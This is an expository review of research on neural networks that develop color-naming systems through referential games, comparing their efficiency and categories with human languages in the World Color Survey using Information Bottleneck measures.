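# Efficient naming systems in communicating neural networks and their likeness to human semantic categories

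## Color words, naming games and how efficiency is measured

Two artificial neural networks can learn to communicate. Researchers give one network something to describe and the other a job that depends on the description. The networks communicate through symbols that start with no meaning, and the researchers adjust both networks according to how well the second does its job. After enough rounds, the symbols work as words with meanings that nobody chose. The first network might send symbol 17 for some things and symbol 402 for others, and the second responds differently to each. Researchers call the study of such codes emergent communication. One of its basic questions is whether words that machines invent to do a task will mean things that people already have words for.

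There is some reason to expect neural networks to develop semantic categories like ours. Human languages divide up the world differently, but within limits. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik (2026), in *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals*, call this "constrained variation" and review two explanations of it. Languages may tend to have meanings that are easy to learn, or meanings that let people communicate efficiently. Neither pressure seems unique to humans, since a network also has to learn its words and also benefits from conveying a lot with few of them. If those pressures shape human vocabularies, machines under the same pressures could end up with similar ones. There is much less reason to expect this if human vocabularies are shaped by human eyes or by what people happen to talk about.

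### Why color

Most comparisons between machine words and human words have used color, partly because colors shade into one another without gaps that would determine where one word ends and the next begins. Color is also useful because languages draw these boundaries in different places, and linguists have recorded them with unusual care.

The main record of color naming across languages is the World Color Survey, which the anthropologist Brent Berlin, the linguist Paul Kay and their colleagues carried out from 1976 to 1980. It followed a much smaller study of color terms in 20 languages that Berlin and Kay published in 1969. *Individual Biases, Cultural Evolution, and the Statistical Nature of Language Universals* (Baronchelli, Loreto and Puglisi, 2015) describes the survey's procedure. The survey covered 110 unwritten languages spoken in small, nonindustrialized societies, with about 24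 native speakers for each. Every speaker saw the same 330 color chips, one at a time in a fixed random order, and gave a basic color term for each. Ten of the chips run from black through gray to white. The other 320 form a grid of 40 hues by 8 levels of lightness, each chip as saturated as its hue and lightness allow.

The result for each language is a naming system, a table that gives the share of speakers who used each word for each chip. The table is usually probabilistic, since speakers of the same language disagree about how to name chips near a category boundary and sometimes chips well inside a category.

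The color terms in these tables cluster across unrelated languages. Kay and Terry Regier located the most representative chip for every term in every language and measured how far these chips scatter from one language to the next. They then rotated each language's system by a random amount and measured the scatter again, repeating this 1,000 times. The scatter in the rotated data was on average 1.14 times as large as in the real data, and the real value was lower than nearly all the rotated ones. A factor of 1.14 still allows large differences between languages. Berlin and Kay also found that languages tend to acquire color terms in a rough order: a language with a word for green will have one for red, and a language with a word for red will have words for dark and light.

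Judging whether two words cover similar colors requires a measure of distance between colors. The usual choice is CIELAB, a three-dimensional color space in which the straight-line distance between two points approximates the difference that people see. The chips form a rectangle on the survey's chart but a lopsided solid in CIELAB, because different hues reach their greatest saturation at different levels of lightness. The most vivid yellows, for example, are much lighter than the most vivid blues. In most of the experiments, the speaker network also receives each color as three CIELAB coordinates, so its input reflects human color vision before it has developed any words.

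### Referential games

The networks develop their words by playing a referential game, in which a speaker sends a signal about a target and a listener must identify or reconstruct it from the signal. The philosopher David Lewis used such games in *Convention* (1969) to explain how signals could gain meanings without anyone first agreeing on them in words. In the modern version, both players are neural networks trained only on how well they do in each round.

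One of the two main forms of naming game is the discrimination game, in which the listener receives a word and a few candidates and has to pick the right one. Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2021), in *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems*, used the simplest case, where the speaker sees one color chip and sends one word, and the listener chooses between that chip and a single distractor. Their speaker had 1,024 words for 330 chips, so it could have given every chip its own name.

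In a reconstruction game, the listener receives only the word and must guess the color. In *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems*, Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier (2023) had the listener choose from the whole grid. The reward decreased as the CIELAB distance between the guess and the target grew, so a near miss received almost as much reward as an exact match.

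The choice of game affects what one can conclude. Rewarding near misses gives the networks information about which colors people find alike, and so favors words that cover compact patches of color space. A discrimination game rewards only telling the target from the distractor, so any preference for compact categories has to come from something else, such as how experimenters pick distractors or how networks generalize from one input to a nearby one.

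Once the speaker is trained, the researchers show it every chip and count how often it uses each word for each chip. Chaabouni and colleagues sampled the speaker's word 25 times for each chip. The counts form the same kind of table that the World Color Survey has for a human language, so the same formulas can score both.

### The Information Bottleneck model

Nearly all of this work takes its formulas from a model that Noga Zaslavsky, Charles Kemp, Terry Regier and Naftali Tishby applied to human color words. *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle* (Zaslavsky, Kemp et al., 2018) starts from the observation that a vocabulary compresses. There are far more colors than words for them, so naming a color discards information, and the question is whether a language discards the right information. The Information Bottleneck is a general principle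 for compressing one variable while keeping as much information as possible about another.

The model has four parts. Something in the world, U, is what the talk is about; here U ranges over the 330 chips. The speaker has a meaning M in mind, which is a spread of probability over the chips, centered on the target. For a chip c, the meaning assigns to each chip u a probability proportional to

exp(−‖u − c‖² / 2σ²),

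where ‖u − c‖ is the CIELAB distance. This is a Gaussian blur: the target gets the most weight, close neighbors get somewhat less and distant colors practically none. Zaslavsky and colleagues set its width σ at a distance at which people can comfortably tell two colors apart. Chaabouni and colleagues give σ² as 64, which makes σ equal to 8 CIELAB units. (Ranjan and Steinert-Threlkeld (2026), in *When Efficient Communication Explains Convexity*, print 64 as the standard deviation, which would smear each color over most of the space and looks like a slip.)

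The speaker then picks a word W with probability q(w|m). The model assumes an ideal listener, whose reconstruction is the average of all the meanings that could have produced that word, each weighted by how likely it is to have produced it.

Two quantities describe a naming system in this model. Its complexity is the mutual information between meanings and words,

I(M;W) = Σ p(m) q(w|m) log₂ [ q(w|m) / q(w) ],

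which is roughly the number of bits that the words carry about what the speaker had in mind. A language with one word for everything has a complexity of 0. A language with k equally used and sharply bounded words has a complexity of log₂ k, so that eight such words cost 3 bits. Accuracy is the mutual information between words and the things they refer to,

I(W;U) = Σ q(w) q(u|w) log₂ [ q(u|w) / p(u) ],

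and it measures how much a word narrows down the color. It also has a reading in terms of the listener. Accuracy equals the information that the speaker's own meanings hold about the world, minus the average gap between the speaker's meaning and the listener's reconstruction. The gap is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure in bits of how far one probability distribution lies from another.

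Both formulas depend on the need distribution p(m), which gives how often each color has to be communicated. Zaslavsky and colleagues inferred one distribution from the naming data and used it for all languages.

The model can distinguish good categories from bad ones only because the blur encodes which colors are alike. Without it, each meaning would put all its weight on one chip, M and U would be the same variable, and accuracy would equal complexity for every naming system. A language that assigned chips to words at random would then be as efficient as English.

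A speaker can always gain accuracy by adding words, at a price in complexity. An efficient system is one that minimizes

I(M;W) − βI(W;U)

for some value of β, a number that sets how much a bit of accuracy is worth. When β is 1 or less, accuracy never repays its cost and the best system has a single word. As β grows without limit, the best system approaches a separate word for every chip. In between, the optimal categories split one after another as β rises, in a sequence that roughly follows Berlin and Kay's order of color terms. Plotting the accuracy of these optimal systems against their complexity gives a curve, the efficiency limit, and no naming system can lie above it.

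Human languages lie just below the theoretical limit. Zaslavsky and colleagues computed the positions of the World Color Survey languages and American English. To guard against overfitting, they estimated the need distribution from four fifths of the languages and tested it on the remaining fifth, in rotation. The average inefficiency was 0.18, on a measure explained below. The same test gave 0.70 under an earlier theory by Regier, Kemp and Kay, which measures complexity by the number of frequent color terms rather than in bits. The optimal systems also resembled the real ones. On a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means unrelated, the average dissimilarity between a language and its matched optimal system was 0.18, compared with 0.47 under the earlier theory.

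Two other facts about the human data recur in the work on machines. First, languages occupy only a short stretch of the limit. Carlsson and colleagues put the complexity of the survey's languages between 0.84 and 2.65 bits, about the same as two to six equally used, sharply bounded words, whereas a system with a name for every chip could reach 8.4 bits. The model does not explain why languages stay in that range, since every point on the curve is optimal for its own β. Second, languages with three color terms are an exception to the resemblance between human and optimal systems. They are efficient, but the optimal three-term system is qualitatively different, and no language in the survey has it.

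### Four shades on a circle

An example small enough to compute by hand shows which naming systems do well on the two quantities. It has four shades, numbered 1 to 4 and arranged in a circle, so each has two neighbors and one opposite. Speakers need to refer to each shade equally often. Each meaning is blurred, with probability 1/2 on its own shade, 1/4 on each neighbor and 0 on the opposite shade.

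Suppose a language has two equally frequent words with sharp boundaries, one for shades 1 and 2 and the other for shades 3 and 4. Its complexity is then log₂ 2 = 1 bit. On hearing the first word, the listener averages the meanings of shades 1 and 2, which are (1/2, 1/4, 0, 1/4) and (1/4, 1/2, 1/4, 0), to get (3/8, 3/8, 1/8, 1/8). Before hearing the word, the listener could only assign probability 1/4 to each shade, so the uncertainty was 2 bits. Afterward it is about 1.81 bits. The word therefore conveys about 0.19 bits, and by symmetry so does the other one.

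A system could instead pair the opposites, with one word for 1 and 3 and another for 2 and 4. Complexity is again 1 bit. But the average of (1/2, 1/4, 0, 1/4) and (0, 1/4, 1/2, 1/4) is (1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4), which is what the listener believed before hearing the word, so accuracy is 0.

| Naming system | Complexity (bits) | Accuracy (bits) | Greatest accuracy possible at that complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
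| One word for everything | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| {1,2} / {3,4} | 1 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| {1,3} / {2,4} | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A word for each shade | 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The limit in the last column is higher than 0.19, the best accuracy from splitting four shades into two equal pairs, because it also covers probabilistic systems. Suppose the speaker has a separate word for each shade but uses it only half the time, and otherwise says something like "thing". That system also has a complexity of 1 bit, but its accuracy is 0.25 bits. No system in this example gets more than a quarter of a bit of accuracy for each bit of complexity, so the split {1,2}/{3,4} is slightly below the limit. Since an optimal system can be probabilistic, real speakers' inconsistency about color names need not count as a flaw.

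Networks can do very well at their game even if their code is inaccurate under this model. Suppose the four shades are used in a discrimination game where the distractor is always a neighbor of the target. A pair of players using {1,3}/{2,4} wins every round, because neighbors never share a word, yet their code's accuracy is 0. With {1,2}/{3,4}, the target and distractor share a word in half the rounds and the listener has to guess, so the pair wins only 75% of rounds.

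Whether a naming system counts as efficient also depends on which things are treated as similar. *On convexity and efficiency in semantic systems* (Imel and Zaslavsky, 2026) gives the example of telling a friend whether to walk straight (forward or backward) or to turn (left or right). Suppose we replace shades 1 and 3 with forward and backward, and shades 2 and 4 with left and right, and each meaning spreads its probability evenly over a direction and its opposite. The two splits then swap scores, so that {1,3}/{2,4} conveys one bit of information for its one bit of complexity, while {1,2}/{3,4} conveys none. For color, the similarities come from CIELAB, which is a model of human vision.

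### Scoring a naming system

Inefficiency states how far a naming system falls short of the limit. Zaslavsky's group defines it as the smallest value, over all β, of

(1/β) × ( F_β[q] − F*_β ),

where F_β[q] is what the system q scores on the objective I(M;W) − βI(W;U) and F*_β is the best score that any system achieves. Because the limit bends over as it climbs, this has a plain geometric meaning: it is the vertical drop from the curve to the system's point, or the accuracy in bits that the system forgoes compared with the best system of equal complexity. For {1,2}/{3,4} it is 0.06, and for {1,3}/{2,4} it is 0.25.

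Chaabouni and colleagues, like Ranjan and Steinert-Threlkeld, instead measure the shortest straight-line distance from the point to the curve, which is never longer than the vertical drop. Human color systems correspond to values of β between 1 and 1.14, where the curve rises at nearly 45 degrees, so the straight-line distance is roughly three quarters of the drop. A network that scores 0.13 by straight-line distance and a language that scores 0.18 by vertical drop could therefore be equally far from the limit, so it is unsafe to compare figures across papers without checking the formula.

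A small inefficiency is also hard to interpret without knowing how a poor naming system would score. Zaslavsky, Regier and colleagues (2019), in *Semantic categories of artifacts and animals reflect efficient coding*, applied the model to Dutch and French names for 192 household containers and found inefficiencies between 0.16 and 0.18 bits. They then randomly reassigned each language's naming patterns to the containers 10,000 times. These scrambled systems averaged about 0.3 bits. The real languages were more efficient than all of their scrambled versions, but by less than 0.15 bits on average.

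Likeness to human categories needs a separate measure. The normalized information distance, or NID, compares two ways of sorting the same things. The information that an item's category in one system gives about its category in the other is divided by the larger of the two systems' entropies, and the result is subtracted from 1. Identical systems score 0, even if they use different words, and unrelated systems score 1. In the four-shade world, the distance between {1,2}/{3,4} and {1,3}/{2,4} is 1, since knowing a shade's word in one language doesn't help predict its word in the other. The distance between {1,2}/{3,4} and the language with a word for each shade is 0.5. The version for probabilistic systems is gNID. In the container data, it separated the real languages from the scrambled ones much more widely than inefficiency did. Real Dutch and French were between 0.09 and 0.12 from their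 optimal counterparts, while the scrambled languages were at nearly 0.6.

The 2018 work compares a language with the optimal system at the matching value of β. Carlsson and colleagues instead report the gNID between a machine's system and the closest language in the survey. This tests human-likeness more directly, but it is also more lenient, because one of the 110 languages may be fairly close by chance.

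Compactness alone can also make a naming system somewhat similar to human ones. Human languages group neighboring colors under the same name, so a system that does this will tend to match them better than a random scatter of names does, wherever its boundaries fall. *Cultural transmission results in convergence towards colour term universals* reports an experiment in which chains of people learned color terms and passed them on, and it uses a rotation test to address this objection to its result. The test shifts a whole system along the hue axis of the chart. Every category keeps its size and shape on the grid but covers different colors, so the red category might land on the yellows. If compactness alone explained the score, the shift should make no difference. But the participants' systems matched the survey's languages better in their original positions than when rotated as far as possible.

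Imel and Zaslavsky applied the test to efficiency. The chart has 40 hues, so each language has 39 shifted copies, and 93% of the survey's languages were more efficient than all 39 of their own. For comparison, they also scored convexity. A category is convex if it contains everything lying between its members. Only 13% of the languages were more convex than all their shifted copies. Shifted languages still have fairly convex categories but lose efficiency, because color space is irregular and real languages fit its irregularities. The test would be useless on the perfectly regular circle of four shades, where {2,3}/{4,1} scores as well as {1,2}/{3,4}.

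Ranjan and Steinert-Threlkeld don't use rotation because a shift that preserves a category's shape on the flat chart does not preserve it in CIELAB, the space the formulas use. A rotated system may therefore score badly partly because rotation has distorted its categories. Instead, they shuffle some of a system's naming probabilities among the colors, which avoids the geometric problem but mostly produces untidy systems that are easy to beat. Rotation seems the better test for this purpose, but it covers only 39 alternatives, all similar to the original, out of an enormous number of possible systems.

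### Efficient, human-like, translatable

With these measures it is possible to keep apart three claims that are easy to run together when a network's vocabulary looks familiar.

A code is efficient if it lies close to the limit for some assumed blur and need distribution. Its categories are human-like if they are close, by NID or gNID, to those of some attested human language. A code can have either property without the other. The optimal system with three color terms is as efficient as a system can be, but nobody speaks it. A machine that copied a human language exactly would be perfectly human-like but would still miss the limit, by 0.18 on average.

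The remaining claim is that the code is translatable, meaning that its signals can be put into human words without losing what the listener uses. This is a weaker claim than that the code has human-like categories. *Colour in Translation Data Models and Benchmarking for Cross Linguistic Colour Naming* gives the example of Greek, which has *galazio* for light blue and *ble* for dark blue where English has one basic word, "blue". A program that translates word for word will make mistakes here, but the phrase "light blue" conveys the meaning of *galazio*. Northern Paiute, a language of the western United States, has kinship terms that a grandparent and a grandchild use for each other. English has no such terms, but it can

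describe them in a phrase, as the previous sentence does. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik describe as a natural idea that all human languages can express the same set of meanings, even if one needs a long phrase where another has a single word. We cannot assume in advance that this also holds for a code that networks invented.

Human-like categories do not guarantee translatability either. Suppose a speaker network has two words for red and chooses between them according to something the experimenters did not vary. Its names for the 330 chips could closely match those of a human language, apart from a pair of apparently harmless synonyms. If the listener responds differently to the two words, translating both as "red" loses part of the message, and no score computed from the chips would reveal the loss. To detect it, one would have to replace the network's words with the proposed human ones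 and test whether the listener still performs as well.

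## Agents rewarded for guessing a similar color

One of the first deep-learning experiments to compare machine words with the World Color Survey used a reconstruction game. In *A reinforcement-learning approach to efficient communication*, Kågebäck, Carlsson and colleagues (2020) asked how a vocabulary could become efficient without anyone designing it. They proposed reinforcement learning as the mechanism, in which a system tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat the ones that earn a reward.

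In each round, the speaker names one of the 330 chips, the listener picks a chip, and the pair earns a reward of

exp(−0.001 × d²),

where d is the CIELAB distance between the target and the guess. An exact guess earns 1. A guess 10 units away, a little more than the distance at which people can comfortably tell two colors apart, still earns 0.90. The reward drops to one half at about 26 units and to 0.08 at 50 units. At 80 units it is 0.002, so the listener might as well have picked any wrong color.

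This reward favors giving similar colors the same name. Suppose there are only four colors, two reds 10 units apart and two blues 10 units apart, with 80 units between any red and any blue. The speaker has two words. If one word covers the reds and the other the blues, the listener can always guess the same member of the pair. It will be right half the time, earning 1, and will otherwise earn 0.90, for an average of 0.95. If each word covers one red and one blue, the average is 0.50. If only exact guesses had been rewarded, both vocabularies would have averaged 0.50, and training would not have favored the first.

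The constant 0.001 sets how sharply the reward falls as a guess gets further from the right color. Carlsson and colleagues point out that a very large constant would reward only exact matches, while a constant of 0 would give every guess the full reward. Kågebäck and his coauthors took 0.001 from a 2007 study by Terry Regier, Paul Kay and Naveen Khetarpal, who had chosen that value when they used the same formula to explain how human languages divide up color.

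### Why this reward leads to compact categories

Jäger, Koch-Metzger and Riedel (2009) had already analyzed rewards of this kind in *Voronoi Languages*. Their game has infinitely many possible targets, a few words and a loss that grows with the distance between target and guess. The listener does best with one fixed guess for each word, which serves as the word's prototype. The speaker then does best by choosing the word whose prototype is closest to the target. The points closer to one prototype than to another all lie on one side of a flat boundary. The set of targets each word covers is the overlap of several such regions, so it is always convex.

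Their full theorem requires a loss that keeps growing at least as fast as it did at first, whereas the color reward levels off once a guess is far from the target. But the step that establishes convex categories requires only that closer guesses earn more, which is true here. Apart from noise, two networks that play this game well should therefore develop convex color categories, regardless of their other properties.

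The theory leaves the location of the boundaries much more open. Jäger and his coauthors give the example of a rectangle that two players must describe with two words. The players may split it into left and right or into top and bottom. Both vocabularies are stable, meaning that small changes only make them worse, but only one is efficient. Learners who start near the inefficient one can get stuck there. Likewise, two networks could divide color space into tidy patches that are nothing like red, yellow or blue.

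### How the networks come to use words

The two networks were tiny, each with a single hidden layer of 20 units, and together they had about 9,000 parameters. They started with random parameters and learned by an algorithm called REINFORCE, which makes each guess more probable in proportion to the reward it earned. The main runs lasted 20,000 episodes, in batches of 100 games.

This kind of training requires working out how a slight change in the speaker's message would have affected the listener. That is impossible when the message is a single word, because choosing a word is all or nothing. During training, the researchers therefore let the speaker send 50 numbers, one for each available word. The numbers were never negative and always added up to 1, so they worked as weights on the words. The researchers added random noise to every number before the message reached the listener.

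The noise makes these messages more like words. Two messages that spread their weight over many words lie close together, so a little noise is enough to confuse one with the other. The messages that are farthest apart put all their weight on a single word, and the speaker's messages moved toward that form during training. After training, the researchers named each chip with its most heavily weighted word and discarded the other numbers, so the final vocabulary could not carry extra information in them.

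With continuous messages, the algorithm can trace an error from the listener back through the message into the speaker and correct both at once, as if they were a single network. People who learn words from each other have no such access, so this is arguably hardly communication between two agents. The researchers also trained some pairs without this shared correction, using a discrete channel where the speaker sent one word at a time and each network learned separately from the shared reward. These pairs took longer to agree and needed larger batches, but their vocabularies were about as close to human ones as those of the pairs trained with continuous messages.

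### Noise and the number of words

The reward does not penalize a large vocabulary. The speaker had 50 words available, and using more words allows better guesses, but the networks used far fewer. The published comparison with human languages covers vocabularies of 3 to 11 words. The researchers controlled how many words the networks used by adding noise in two places.

In the main experiment, Kågebäck and his coauthors added noise to the color itself, so the speaker saw the wrong shade while the reward still depended on the true one. They ran 25 pairs of agents at each of ten noise levels, with the variance doubling from 1 up to 512. At the highest level, the shade the speaker saw was typically about 39 CIELAB units from the true one. A speaker that can't tell two reds apart gains little from having a word for each, and the pairs with noisier vision settled on fewer words. The researchers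 suggest a parallel in human languages. An exact color word is of little use for picking out a tree, because its color changes over the year, but people in industrial societies have more use for exact colors and tend to have more words for them.

Noise in the channel also reduced the number of words, steeply at first and then leveling off. A simple example in *Effects of noise on the grammar of languages* (Bauch, 2024) shows why a noisy channel makes words less valuable. The targets lie on a line from −1/2 to 1/2, the speaker has one word for the left half and one for the right, and the channel swaps the words with probability p. If the loss is the squared distance, the listener's best guesses are −(1−2p)/4 and (1−2p)/4. With a perfect channel, those are the midpoints of the two halves, and the words remove 75% of the loss from always guessing the center. If the channel swaps a quarter of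 the words, the best guesses move halfway back to the center and the words remove only 19% of that loss.

More noise does not always mean fewer words, though. In *DeepColor*, a forerunner of the experiment, Kågebäck, Dubhashi and Sayeed (2018) found that heavy noise shrank the vocabulary but that having no noise could shrink it too. They suspected that a little noise makes training more stable. In *Noisy Population Dynamics Lead to Efficiently Compressed Semantic Systems*, Imel, Futrell and colleagues (2023) simulated populations playing signaling games and observed that noisy perception can also lead to more efficient systems.

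In the Information Bottleneck model, the researcher directly sets the penalty on complexity. Noise had a similar effect in the color game, although the networks' objective contained no term for complexity. I would count this as the experiment's most useful idea if its results didn't raise doubt about whether human vocabularies are small for the same reason.

### Efficiency compared with human languages

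Kågebäck and his coauthors used several older measures to compare machine and human vocabularies with the same number of words. They did not measure how far their networks' vocabularies were from the efficiency limit.

One of these, expected surprise, is the number of bits of information about the chip that the listener still lacks after hearing the word. A sharply bounded category of n chips leaves log₂ n bits missing, so a language with three equal categories scores 6.8 bits and one with eleven scores 4.9. The networks' scores fit earlier measurements of human speakers. But for sharply bounded words, the score depends only on the size of the categories. Scattering each word's chips at random across the chart would not change it, just as accuracy equals complexity in the Information Bottleneck model when there is no blur.

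The other measures account for similarity. One is a communication cost for a listener who favors colors that closely resemble the rest of the named category. By this measure, human languages did better than random partitions with equal numbers of chips per word, but worse than partitions that a clustering algorithm computed directly from CIELAB distances. The networks followed the human languages closely.

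The researchers also scored the naming systems for well-formedness, a measure from the 2007 study. The score sums similarity minus one half over every pair of chips with the same name, so pairs closer than about 26 units raise it and more distant pairs lower it. The networks came close to the best score that the clustering algorithm could find, and several human languages scored about as well.

These results are weaker evidence than they look, because both similarity-based measures use exp(−0.001 × d²), the formula used to train the networks. Two networks that have learned the game are almost certain to score well on them. Random partitions are also very easy to beat. The researchers acknowledged that rotated human systems might be harder to beat and left that test for future work.

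Treating the best-clustered partition as the ideal for human languages has a further problem. The 2007 study considered at most six categories. *Does optimal partitioning of color space account for universal color categorization?* (Jraissati and Douven, 2017) applied the same criterion to larger numbers, and the results were mixed for seven to ten categories and unsatisfactory for eleven.

### Likeness to human categories

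To compare the categories themselves, Kågebäck and his coauthors used the adjusted Rand index, which measures how often two vocabularies agree on whether a pair of chips shares a name, corrected for chance. Unlike NID, it is higher for more similar vocabularies. Identical vocabularies score 1 and unrelated ones about 0. The averages for some vocabulary sizes were as follows.

| Number of words | Human and human | Network and network | Human and network | Human and CIELAB clustering |
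|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| 7 | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.41 |
| 9 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| 11 | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.31 | 0.37 |

Random partitions scored 0 for similarity to human languages at every vocabulary size, and the networks' vocabularies scored higher. But the networks' vocabularies were much less similar to human languages than human languages were to one another. With seven words, the vocabularies of separate pairs of networks agreed with each other at least as well as human languages did, so the networks were settling on fairly consistent boundaries that differed from human ones.

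The last column poses the biggest problem for the experiment. At every size from 3 to 11 words, the clustering algorithm came closer to human languages than the networks did, although the algorithm involved no speaker, listener or learning. The researchers attribute the gap between networks and humans to aspects of human biology and environment that their agents lacked. But the clustering algorithm lacked them too, so they can't be the whole explanation.

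Some of the gap probably comes from the noise. Human languages with few color terms separate light from dark, but the networks' small vocabularies largely did not. The researchers added equal noise in all three directions of CIELAB, but the chips vary least in lightness, with a standard deviation of 23.3 units compared with 29.0 and 32.9 in the other two directions. At the highest level, the noise had a standard deviation of 22.6 units in each direction, nearly matching that of the chips in lightness. Small vocabularies appeared only under heavy noise, so the networks had trouble distinguishing light from dark in the cases where human languages rely on that distinction most. The researchers concluded that something besides this kind of noise may influence how many color words a human language has. They also suggested that people may need to talk about some colors more than others, which their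 uniform need distribution did not account for.

The order in which words appeared showed the same weakness. In snapshots from one training run, new words tended to split existing categories, much as Berlin and Kay had proposed for human languages. But the color words did not appear in Berlin and Kay's order, which begins with light and dark.

### What the networks add to the reward

The reward alone favors compact categories, so the experiment can't show that communication makes networks see color as people do. It shows that two learners with random starting points can agree on a small set of discrete words through trial and error, and that limits on what they see and transmit can keep the set small.

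Even this doesn't require neural networks. *The evolution of efficient compression in signaling games* (Imel, 2023) used a reward of the same form for a game about ten points on a line. In one version, the players kept a running tally for each choice and added to it whenever that choice was rewarded. Their codes usually ended up near the limit given by a closely related theory of compression, and mostly did better than versions with the signals shuffled. The complexity of the codes depended largely on how generously near misses were rewarded. There were exceptions, especially when the reward required fine distinctions, and the resulting codes were often far from the limit. *Agent-based imitation dynamics can yield efficiently compressed population-level vocabularies* (Imel, Futrell and colleagues, 2026) extends this work to populations whose members imitate one another.

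The original game was also less successful at keeping vocabularies small than the 2020 results suggest. When Carlsson and colleagues later reran it with their own settings, many of the resulting systems were more complex than any in the World Color Survey. Researchers also needed a different game, such as the discrimination game that Chaabouni and colleagues used, to test whether networks would form compact color categories without rewards for near misses.

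## Agents that must tell two colors apart

The reconstruction game rewarded a near miss almost as much as an exact guess, which by itself favored compact categories. Chaabouni and colleagues instead trained their networks in a discrimination game with a single distractor. The training signal depended only on how much probability the listener gave to the right chip, so confusing two similar colors earned no more than confusing two different ones.

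The training did not penalize a large vocabulary. Each pair had 1,024 words available, enough to give every chip its own word, and a pair that did so would have won every round. The speaker had three hidden layers of 1,000 units each, while the listener had a single layer of five units. On average, a pair played about 6 million rounds before its performance leveled off.

The researchers deliberately used ordinary engineering components. They compare deep networks to animal models in biology. Nobody designed these networks to resemble people, so a pattern that both show may have a common cause. Experimenters can also alter a network in ways that would be impossible with a person.

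### Discriminative need

The researchers varied how far apart the target and distractor colors had to be. They set the minimum distance at a percentile of the CIELAB distances between all pairs of chips. At the 50th percentile, the minimum is the median distance, so the closest half of pairs never appear together. At the 20th percentile, only the closest fifth are excluded, so the networks have to make finer distinctions.

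This minimum distance represents what the researchers call discriminative need. People in industrial societies may often have to tell apart goods that differ only in shade. An earlier study of the Tsimané, a nonindustrialized community in Bolivia, found that speakers used color terms only to distinguish familiar artificial objects. The researchers also wanted to vary how often each color comes up in different communities, but they had no data on that. Their model leaves out people's ability to meet an unusual need with a longer phrase, such as "light grayish blue".

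The minimum distance also affects which categories work best. If the distractor is always the shade opposite the target on the four-shade circle, agents win every round with the code {1,2}/{3,4}, but only half with {1,3}/{2,4}, because it gives target and distractor the same word. This ranking is the reverse of the one for neighboring distractors. If the distractor can be any of the other three shades, agents win five rounds out of six with either code.

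A minimum distance therefore brings some information about similarity back into the training. The agents lose no rounds when two chips closer than the minimum share a name, but they lose some when more distant chips do. This favors compact categories less strongly than the reconstruction reward does, because it treats all pairs below the minimum alike.

### Near the limit with few words

Chaabouni and colleagues tried seven minimum distances, from the 20th to the 80th percentile. Below the 20th, the networks failed to learn the game, and above the 80th, some chips had no distractor far enough away. The researchers trained 20 pairs at each setting, 140 in total, and analyzed the 60 that reached a success rate of at least 95%.

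All 60 naming systems were close to the efficiency limit, with inefficiencies in the range of human languages. Their complexity was between 0.84 and 2.8 bits, almost the same range as in the World Color Survey, though most were toward the upper end. English is more complex than any of them. The findings did not change with a different need distribution, which gave some colors more weight than others.

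None of the networks settled on a system of only two color words, and such systems are also very rare in human languages. Even when the researchers changed the game so that two words were enough for perfect play, the networks used at least three. The researchers have no explanation for this.

The 95% threshold could explain why very crude codes are absent, since a pair of agents with too few words loses too many rounds to meet it. Very fine codes would meet it more easily, so their absence needs another explanation.

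When Chaabouni and colleagues drew distractors at random, with no minimum distance from the target, they again found highly efficient codes, but no pair of networks reached 95% success. If target and distractor share a word, the listener can only guess, so a pair can reach 95% only if this happens in at most a tenth of rounds. With random distractors and sharply bounded words, that requires at least ten words and about 3.3 bits of complexity. No network in the main experiment had a code that complex, and neither does any language in the survey.

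### Simpler than perfect play requires

Perhaps the networks' codes are simple because the game required nothing more complex. To test this, the researchers built codes with fuzzy c-means, a clustering algorithm that sorts the chips into overlapping groups. They treated each group as a word, paired each code with an ideal listener, and looked for the simplest code that won every round.

| Minimum distance (percentile) | Success rate of the best network pair | Complexity of its code (bits) | Complexity of the simplest perfect clustering code (bits) | Difference (bits) |
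|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 95.45% | 2.50 | 5.39 | 2.89 |
| 30 | 96.97% | 2.28 | 4.34 | 2.06 |
| 40 | 95.76% | 2.23 | 4.01 | 1.78 |
| 50 | 98.79% | 2.68 | 3.75 | 1.07 |
| 60 | 96.97% | 2.17 | 3.44 | 1.27 |
| 70 | 97.56% | 2.30 | 3.39 | 1.09 |
| 80 | 98.78% | 2.24 | 3.12 | 0.88 |

At the hardest setting, the perfect clustering code is as complex as a code with 42 equally used words, while the networks' code is as complex as one with fewer than six. The networks didn't make finer distinctions, even though they were still losing rounds and could have won more by doing so.

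The comparison makes the networks look somewhat more economical than they were, because the last few percent of success can take many bits. In the few cases where clustering codes had success rates similar to the networks', Chaabouni and colleagues found that the clustering codes were simpler on average. So the networks, which fell short of perfect success, also did not find the simplest code for the success rate they reached.

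The table also suggests that discriminative need had little influence on the complexity of the networks' codes. The complexity needed by the clustering codes falls by more than 2 bits from the hardest setting to the easiest, while the best network codes stay between 2.17 and 2.68 bits with no steady decline. Across all 60 runs, complexity tended to fall as the minimum distance grew, but no two settings differed significantly. Something other than the game's difficulty seems to have kept the codes simple.

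### Making the channel less discrete

The researchers suspected that the discrete channel was responsible. They fixed the minimum distance between the two colors at the median and trained pairs of agents in four ways, which differed in how closely the speaker's messages resembled single words during training. After training, every speaker had to use single words.

One group learned with REINFORCE, the trial-and-error algorithm from the reconstruction game. The speaker picked one word at random according to its current probabilities, and the listener received only that word, so the channel was discrete throughout.

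The other three groups used a method called Gumbel-Softmax, which replaces the single word with a set of weights on all the words. If p_i is the speaker's probability for word i and g_i is a random number drawn afresh for each word, the weight on word i is

y_i = exp[(g_i + log p_i)/τ] / Σ_j exp[(g_j + log p_j)/τ].

The temperature τ sets how evenly the weights are spread. Suppose there are only two words, and g + log p is 2 for one and 0 for the other. At a temperature of 1, the weights are 0.88 and 0.12, so the message is close to a single word. At 5 they are 0.60 and 0.40, and at 10 they are 0.55 and 0.45. At these higher temperatures the listener receives a blend of the two words, and its exact proportions can carry information that a single word cannot.

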